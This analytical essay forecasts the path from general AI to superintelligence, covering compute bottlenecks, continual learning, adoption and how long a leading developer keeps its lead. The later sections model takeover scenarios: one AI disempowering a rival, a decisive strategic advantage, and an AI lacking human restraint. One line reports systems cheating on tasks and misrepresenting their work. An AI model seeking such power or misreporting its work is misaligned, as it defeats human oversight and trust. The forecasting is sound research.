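A self-sustaining loop in software would make general AI superintelligent only if the gains spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere, and think runaway improvement in the narrow ones is more likely in the near term. Software and mathematics are easy to check automatically, so a system can practise them endlessly, which it can't do with running a hospital or a negotiation. AI might therefore become astonishingly good at mathematics but improve slowly in messier fields, which would fall short of superintelligence. However, a narrow system might also discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

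The loop can also stall if AI can improve only part of the training process. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and expect AI's uneven abilities to cause them. An observer in the middle of a growth spurt would have trouble telling it from an intelligence explosion.

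Whether general AI quickly becomes superintelligence also depends on how much progress that requires. Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years' worth of progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. They think three years' worth of progress will probably fit into a single year, but ten years' worth probably won't. Six falls between the two, so even on a model that favors the idea, and after a company has fully automated its research, a quick transition to superintelligence is about as likely as not.

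The explosion would also depend on people not slowing it down. Davidson and Houlden assume that no one pauses to understand what the systems are doing, make them safe or assess legal risk. A company might choose to work that way, but the explosion would then be partly a result of that choice.

The present evidence doesn't meet these requirements. No company has reported research that runs without people, measured progress hasn't clearly accelerated, and the best available calculation puts the feedback below the threshold. But this isn't strong reassurance. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the chance of a large acceleration before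 full automation, so waiting until the index shows work at AL5 could be too late.

General AI could also lead to superintelligence with the help of continued outside investment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two further loops, in which AI improves the design of chips and expands their production. Both need factories and a great deal of money. If the software loop is too weak, companies can keep buying hardware and hiring people, as they do now, and capability would keep rising as long as someone paid for it.

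## What training, experience and adoption still require

One objection to the idea that general AI would quickly dominate the economy starts from the difference between general ability and learned skill. A system might reason as well as the best people and still not know how to do most jobs on its first day. Similarly, a chemical engineer who graduated top of her class can't immediately run a particular refinery. She would need months to learn what only the people at the plant know, such as which valve sticks and which alarm the night shift ignores.

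AI companies need compute to train their systems and test improvements. The systems also need practice tasks and feedback to learn particular kinds of work, as well as experience that exists only inside firms, laboratories and factories. Customers then have to change how they work before the systems earn much money. A shortage of compute for experiments would mainly slow progress from general AI to superintelligence, while missing experience and slow adoption would mainly delay income from capable systems.

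### Compute for training and experiments

An AI company has to divide its chips among serving customers, running AI systems that do research, running those systems' experiments and training the next model. If a system could do expert research at today's running costs, research labour would no longer be scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. But machine learning ideas need testing, and all those AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

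A simple formula shows how this bottleneck works:

research output = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling labour raises output to 1.33, multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82, and multiplying it by a thousand raises output to 1.998. Unlimited labour removes the first term and leaves 1/0.5, so output can never more than double while compute stays fixed. Similarly, instant thinking would only halve the length of a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. Doubling compute would raise the limit on output to 4.

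The ceiling depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. With the same equal weights on labour and compute, a higher elasticity gives a much higher ceiling.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible research with fixed compute |
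|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present pace |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI has suggested that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Studies of factories typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas automated research might change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. AI companies can also try ideas on small models first, an option that a washing-machine factory lacks.

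Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that where it falls in this range makes little difference until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. He may underestimate the difference. Ten times the labour speeds up research 2.8 times at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 times at 1, which is a small gap. But a thousand times the labour speeds it up about 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, so the bottleneck would already remove two-thirds of the possible speed.

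Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so how far companies shifted towards compute indicates how well it replaces researchers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

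Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with either no bottleneck or a total one, depending on the assumption.

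Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it effectively holds the number of large experiments constant. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but only the lower figure implies a ceiling on the pace of progress. That ceiling might not matter much, since with equal weights it would be roughly 300 times the present pace.

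In his essay, Davidson replies to the pessimistic version, in which algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than before. If they were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a copy of Davidson's essay on another site, added that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this compelling against the simple formula, but less so against the pessimistic version. Some evidence does suggest that large experiments matter. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes University of Chicago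 research which found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

Fixed compute could keep software progress from accelerating even without imposing a hard ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute at about two-thirds of research spending. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is exactly 1, holding compute fixed cuts the effective returns to research by two-thirds, which takes all of the essay's estimates below the level needed for accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden reduced their figure by only a quarter for the same reason. Using the larger reduction instead would lower their median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

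The answer seems to depend on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, and there is no good public data on that. Even the recent theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

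### Practice and feedback for particular jobs

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Companies have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a supply of tasks and a way to score the attempts. Many software tasks can be scored automatically, but scoring a biology task may require a slow, expensive experiment with a noisy result.

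Where no automatic score exists, companies pay people to provide one. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for software such as web browsers and Excel. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. Patel infers from this spending that the companies don't expect models to learn as people do anytime soon. People don't rehearse every program they might one day use, and models that learned the same way wouldn't need the practice environments.

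Patel accepts that teaching a common skill once, such as using a browser, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but does not accept this for skills specific to one employer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another explanation in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared the practice tasks to the texts used to train early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection, mostly fan fiction as he recalls, and what it learned carried over poorly to other writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei expects what models learn through reinforcement learning to carry over more broadly too, as companies add more kinds of task. He concedes that it is a real puzzle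 why models need to train on trillions of words when people don't.

He is almost sure that models will handle all of coding within a year or two, but he has some doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people and that the problem is fundamental.

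### Half the time and nearly every time

A model that can do a task may still fail too often for people to rely on it. METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR estimates a time horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of exactly 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It would complete about 80% of five-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, but the longest usable tasks get much shorter when mistakes have serious consequences.

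*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research agents still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Amodei named reliability at using a computer as one of the things holding back deployment. He said scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. But a job made up of five such tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed only about 17% of the time without corrections.

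When work is easy to check, checking can make up for poor reliability, which is another reason software has been an early success. In other fields, a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Chan and colleagues note that current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so an employer can't rely on the model's own account of whether it succeeded.

### Learning on the job

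Patel set out his main objection in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that the models did not improve and began each session with the same abilities as before. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, learning what his audience liked and correcting their own mistakes.

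Patel compares teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No set of instructions would be good enough. Models adapt within a session, and their suggestions often improve after Patel rewrites a paragraph, but they lose that understanding when the session ends. Written summaries preserve only some of it. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

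In his later essay, Patel describes a biologist who told an AI researcher that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but notes that the model would have to learn how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and that tomorrow the biologist will have some other small task. Building a training process for each task would take more work than it saved, and human workers are valuable partly because they don't need one.

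In the comments on the June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed how deep the problem is. He suggested that people may learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning already does in a cruder way. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but they are improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Patel about much else but expected flexible learning much sooner, because automated researchers would speed up the search for it. He gave even odds of it arriving by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032.

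Patel thinks it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover a method that people have failed to find for most of a century. This seems too strong, because people who couldn't fly designed aeroplanes, and a system can help to invent an ability it lacks. But his argument gives a reason to doubt that the invention would come quickly, since researchers learn from experience on the job.

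When Patel asked him about this in February 2026, Amodei said that models might not need to learn as people do. A new programmer can take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context, the material it can consider at one time. A context of a million tokens (short pieces of text) would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought that this ability and the breadth of what models learn in training would get at least most of the way to "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very powerful AI, and might be enough to reach it. He described longer contexts as an engineering problem and saw a good chance that companies would solve continual learning, the field's term for learning on the job, within a year or two.

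Patel pointed out that programming is unusual in how much of its knowledge is written down. A video editor's sense of what the audience wants, for example, is not. Amodei replied that a capable enough system could acquire it by watching earlier episodes, reading reactions online and asking the staff questions, and he guessed that this would be possible in one to three years. New employees start in much the same way, but they also remember the answers. Neither man offers much evidence beyond testimony. Patel is generalising from one small business, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the technology.

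### Pooling what every copy learns

If models did learn on the job, the objection could become an argument that power will concentrate. A person who spends six months learning to edit videos has learned one job, whereas a million copies of a model could work in a million jobs and combine their lessons, so that each copy would soon know what all of them had learned. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without further progress in algorithms. Greenblatt cautioned that it would take longer if this kind of learning needed a lot of compute. Millidge suggested to Patel a version in which specialised agents learn on the job and send their lessons to a "hive mind", a central model that periodically trains on all of them.

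The supplier with the most copies at work would collect the most experience, which would improve its product and attract more customers. RAND has modelled how learning from deployment could widen an early lead in this way. The value of a lead in experience depends on how soon additional experience stops helping. A supplier with five times its rival's experience would make 55% fewer errors if errors fall with the square root of experience, but only 15% fewer if they fall with the tenth root, a difference customers might not notice.

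Some lessons are also too local to be worth pooling. Knowing how one laboratory prepares its slides is little help in another, although knowing how to learn a laboratory's habits quickly might be useful in both. And a firm whose main advantage is its know-how has good reason to forbid its AI supplier from sharing what the AI learns there with competitors.

Patel doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market. He grants that a sudden, complete solution would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. But he expects a partial version to come first, and rivals could learn from it how the method worked, then copy and improve it. His December essay adds that people also expected user engagement and synthetic data to give the leader a self-reinforcing advantage, yet the leading companies still change places every month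 or so.

This argument is stronger for the training method than for the experience. A rival can reconstruct a method from hints, gossip and a few well-chosen hires, but those sources won't give it a year of lessons from a million workplaces. It could perhaps recover those lessons by training on the answers that the leader's model gives.

### Adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy slowly even if the technology improves quickly. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

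Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and spreading those products through the economy, each of which has its own pace. Narayanan's slides give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters. Much larger changes come later, when people adapt what they do to the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to trail capability by decades because institutions and regulation limit its speed. They also argue, in *AGI is not a milestone*, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

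In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't follow, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still come from a technology unlike any earlier one. But oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. That part of the dispute bears most directly on who will have the world's income by then.

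Patel makes a different objection, calling slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that aren't good enough. Using an example from the writer Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants find work quickly in an economy that is new to them, and that a truly human-level AI should find it easier. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI worker that had already proved reliable instead of hiring someone untested. If Patel is right, adoption will be slow only until models gain the missing capability, and could then be very fast.

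Amodei agrees that today's models fall well short of general AI, but he insists that some of the delay comes from customers. He points out that individual developers and small start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large enterprises do. Both get the same product, so missing capability doesn't easily explain the difference. A large enterprise has to get legal and security approval, convince its leaders to spend the money and train perhaps 3,000 developers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption lags, but the lag here is a matter of months, in a field where mistakes are fairly easy to reverse. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025, reaching $9–10 billion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that the annualised figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

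Across the whole economy, adoption looks much slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, discuss survey data from the US Census Bureau. In that survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. Technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, though, and the survey counts a firm as a user whether it has automated a department or used AI to draft a few emails.

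Profits have changed even less. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The benefits may come later, or companies may already be passing them on to customers because of competition, and the survey can't show which.

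Software should be where AI has its fastest effects, but even there the gains shrink between writing code and reaching customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Amodei has likewise called the share of code written by AI a very weak measure of productivity, and in February he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

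The bottleneck formula gives coding a weight of about 0.36 if 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases. Everything else, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it, has a weight of 0.64. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56%. These weights are rough because the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range, but a company in this position would gain more from automating the rest of the process than from a better coder.

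### Delays and permanent limits

Most of these obstacles only cause delays. The ceiling on research exists only while compute is fixed, and compute is growing quickly. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of it in 2026, and that this amount was about tripling each year. In the worked example, tripling total compute would raise the ceiling from 2 to 6, and tripling it again would raise the ceiling to 18.

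But slow adoption can delay that growth. Data centres take a year or two to build, so companies have to order them before they know how much customers will spend. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough compute to support $1 trillion of revenue and received only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A company that can't be sure how quickly hospitals and banks will buy may therefore build less than it would want for research.

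Missing local experience doesn't look like a permanent limit either. People acquire it all the time, and nobody has given a good reason why machines could never find a way to do the same. Time-consuming physical processes are harder to avoid. A medical trial has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond. Amodei observes that covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places decades after the first vaccine. More intelligence might improve the design of a trial or a vaccination campaign, but it can't eliminate the wait.

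Slow adoption can still determine who benefits. If hospitals take ten years to hand over much of their work and a rival matches the first developer's system after one, the first developer will face competition for nine of those years. Pooled learning could instead favor the first developer. If the most valuable skills come only from work inside hospitals, a supplier that starts there a year early has a year of experience that its rival lacks, and slow adoption elsewhere may give it time to gain more.

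## How long a leading developer stays ahead

The first developer to reach general AI will be the only one with it until a rival catches up, which in AI has lately taken months. A lead of a few months could be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the technology is advancing at the time and how quickly the rival can copy it.

### Bostrom's argument

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the time it would take to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence with the usual time gap between rival projects. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and there may never be one with an overwhelming lead. At a moderate speed, either outcome is possible.

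To find the usual gap, he looks at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Months until the other followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
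| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Three of the gaps are four months or less and three are three years or more, so the average of about two years describes none of them well. Bostrom says gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Gaps were much longer in the distant past, when China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and he thinks they have narrowed as knowledge has spread faster.

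He suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics didn't publish them until 1976 and 1978. So a lead in ideas can last for years if its owner keeps it secret, and outsiders may not know it exists. But frontier AI also needs enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a mathematical discovery.

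A leading project can end up far ahead of its rival even if their transitions to superintelligence overlap. Suppose the transition to strong superintelligence takes each project a year, and the leader starts six months earlier. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Progress is very fast for the last three months. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens as soon as the first one goes over the top.

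He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. But the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from watching the leader, and that three months is long enough to make the lead impossible to challenge.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of how long is long enough. The first AI to complete the transition prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the second, and the second prepares a defence. The first wins if

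attack time < lag + defence time

The calculation leaves out the length of the transition because it is assumed to be the same for both sides. If the lag is seven weeks and the defence takes two, the attacker has to be ready within nine weeks.

In one of the model's examples, someone expects rivals to be months behind the leader and expects attack and defence to take days, which puts the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attack takes days. An attack that could disarm a nuclear power might take years to prepare, and nuclear powers have had part of their defence in place for decades. The model also includes only one round of conflict and no bargaining.

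### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the nuclear industry of any country that tried to follow. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The United States could also have used its monopoly to bargain for a strong international government.

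The American government proposed a version of the bargain in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, the United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he refused.

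One possible reason the United States did not become a singleton is that the few atomic bombs it had at first could not have defeated the Soviet Union. If so, even a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon may not be enough to create a singleton.

Another possibility is that American leaders could have taken control but chose not to. Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. People also follow rules that forbid some acts, however much they would gain. And conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then do the same to the other twenty-five.

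An AI system that acted as a single agent might have none of these inhibitions. If so, the restraint of 1945–49 would be some evidence of how human leaders behave when they are far ahead, but very little evidence of how a machine would behave.

### A lag in time and a gap in capability

A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's present level of capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do today. The same lag produces a larger gap when capability doubles faster. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag means the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lag means the leader is about 400 times as capable.

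| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 | about 38,000 |

I chose these lags because they are close to recent ones.

A model typically stays at the top of the rankings for about seven weeks. Open-weight models lag by roughly four months, and Chinese models lag by an average of seven months.

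In the discussion that KatjaGrace opened, Paul Christiano wrote in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase. If capability doubles every two weeks, a four-month lead makes a developer's system about 400 times as capable as its rival's. But Christiano was writing about output, and a system that is 400 times as capable on some scale may not produce 400 times as much.

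The very large factors also depend on the lag staying the same while everything else speeds up.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

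His evidence comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He infers that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and just under four months should be worth as much as thirty years was then. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

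Kokotajlo also argued that a project doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to stay ahead. It can keep its own discoveries secret while using everything others publish, so it always has more to work with than any one rival. He didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because people and their institutions would be much the same as now. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy and would need to for only a few years.

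Rivals might respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could gain a decisive advantage itself.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) corrects a mistake in its author's earlier argument, which confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader has doubled its secret stock to 200 ideas, the rival is now only about ten weeks behind.

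Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This is what happens if each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

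In the extreme case, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. A four-month lag when capability doubles every four months becomes a two-week lag when it doubles every two weeks, and the leader is still ahead by only a factor of 2. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

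A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the lead in ideas might be what matters, in which case the correction would weaken his argument less. He replied "Maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". The leader's advantage in the example grew from 100 ideas to 200, but by then both sides had thousands of others, and it's unclear whether 200 secret ideas are worth more at that point than 100 were earlier.

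He now thinks that a gradual transition makes a decisive advantage less likely to the extent that many projects share in the progress. He still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He also thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks may not speed up as much as research.

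### How rivals catch up

With the correction, the result depends on how much of the leader's knowledge gets out. Knowledge gets out most easily through publication, which a leader can stop at any time. The leader can still read what others publish, at least until they stop too. KatjaGrace points out that before Bostrom's crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

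Employees who move to a rival take with them the methods they used and their knowledge of what didn't work, which rarely appears in papers. If Kokotajlo is right that much of the progress comes from a few talented people, a single departure could transfer a lot of expertise.

In distillation, a rival sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy much of the model's behaviour this way without learning how the leader produced it. This only works if the rival can get the answers, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its model private instead of selling access.

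Espionage could matter more for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but, as Kokotajlo notes, still took four more years to build its own weapon. Bomb designs are useless without plants to make the fissile material, whereas someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters can run it as soon as they have enough compute.

Developers of open-weight models give away their models' weights. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the leader, anyone with enough compute can stay within four months of the leader, however poor their own research is.

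Bostrom doubted that rivals could always keep up with a leader by imitating it, because a developer that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods or have the systems to use them. He added that an AI system running its own project would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

Kokotajlo added in a later online exchange with Tom Davidson that once AI systems do the research, no human will have the important knowledge, so nobody can take it to a competitor or a foreign government. A leader with better AI should also be harder to hack. Rivals could still take its products apart, but if they work at human speed and the leader works a hundred times faster, what they learn will already be obsolete.

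Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought most technology spreads through sales and publications anyway. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that this is true only if the copier has AI of similar quality. Davidson granted that copying might well be too slow if followers were six months behind in a very fast software explosion, but he expected them to have roughly equal AI once the explosion ended.

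Suppose people would need a year to copy a product. A rival whose AI makes it 50 times as fast could copy it in about a week, during which a leader working at 100 times human speed would make two years of ordinary progress. If the rival had no such AI, the leader would make a century of progress before the copy was finished. Copying therefore helps a rival most when it is already close to the leader. Kokotajlo's argument also requires research that runs almost entirely without people. The leading companies haven't reached that point, so staff can still move to rivals and human spies can still operate.

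### The record so far

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

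These figures count models, not companies, so they understate how long a company stays ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, led for seven weeks in spring 2026 before another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, overtook it. Some changes of lead are also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in one edition of the index and slightly above it in another, so whether Google took the lead that February depends on the edition. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it scored 161.0 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error of several points.

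Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The lag used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used data from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

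The measured length of a lead depends a good deal on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, finds that GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But in Epoch AI's table, GLM-5.2 scores slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

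The 8-point gap in capability looks larger than a four-month lag would suggest. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the gap is equivalent to about 3.4 times the efficiency.

For many uses, a follower doesn't have to close that gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A customer who needs one of those tasks done may not care that a better model exists, but a government worried about its military position probably would.

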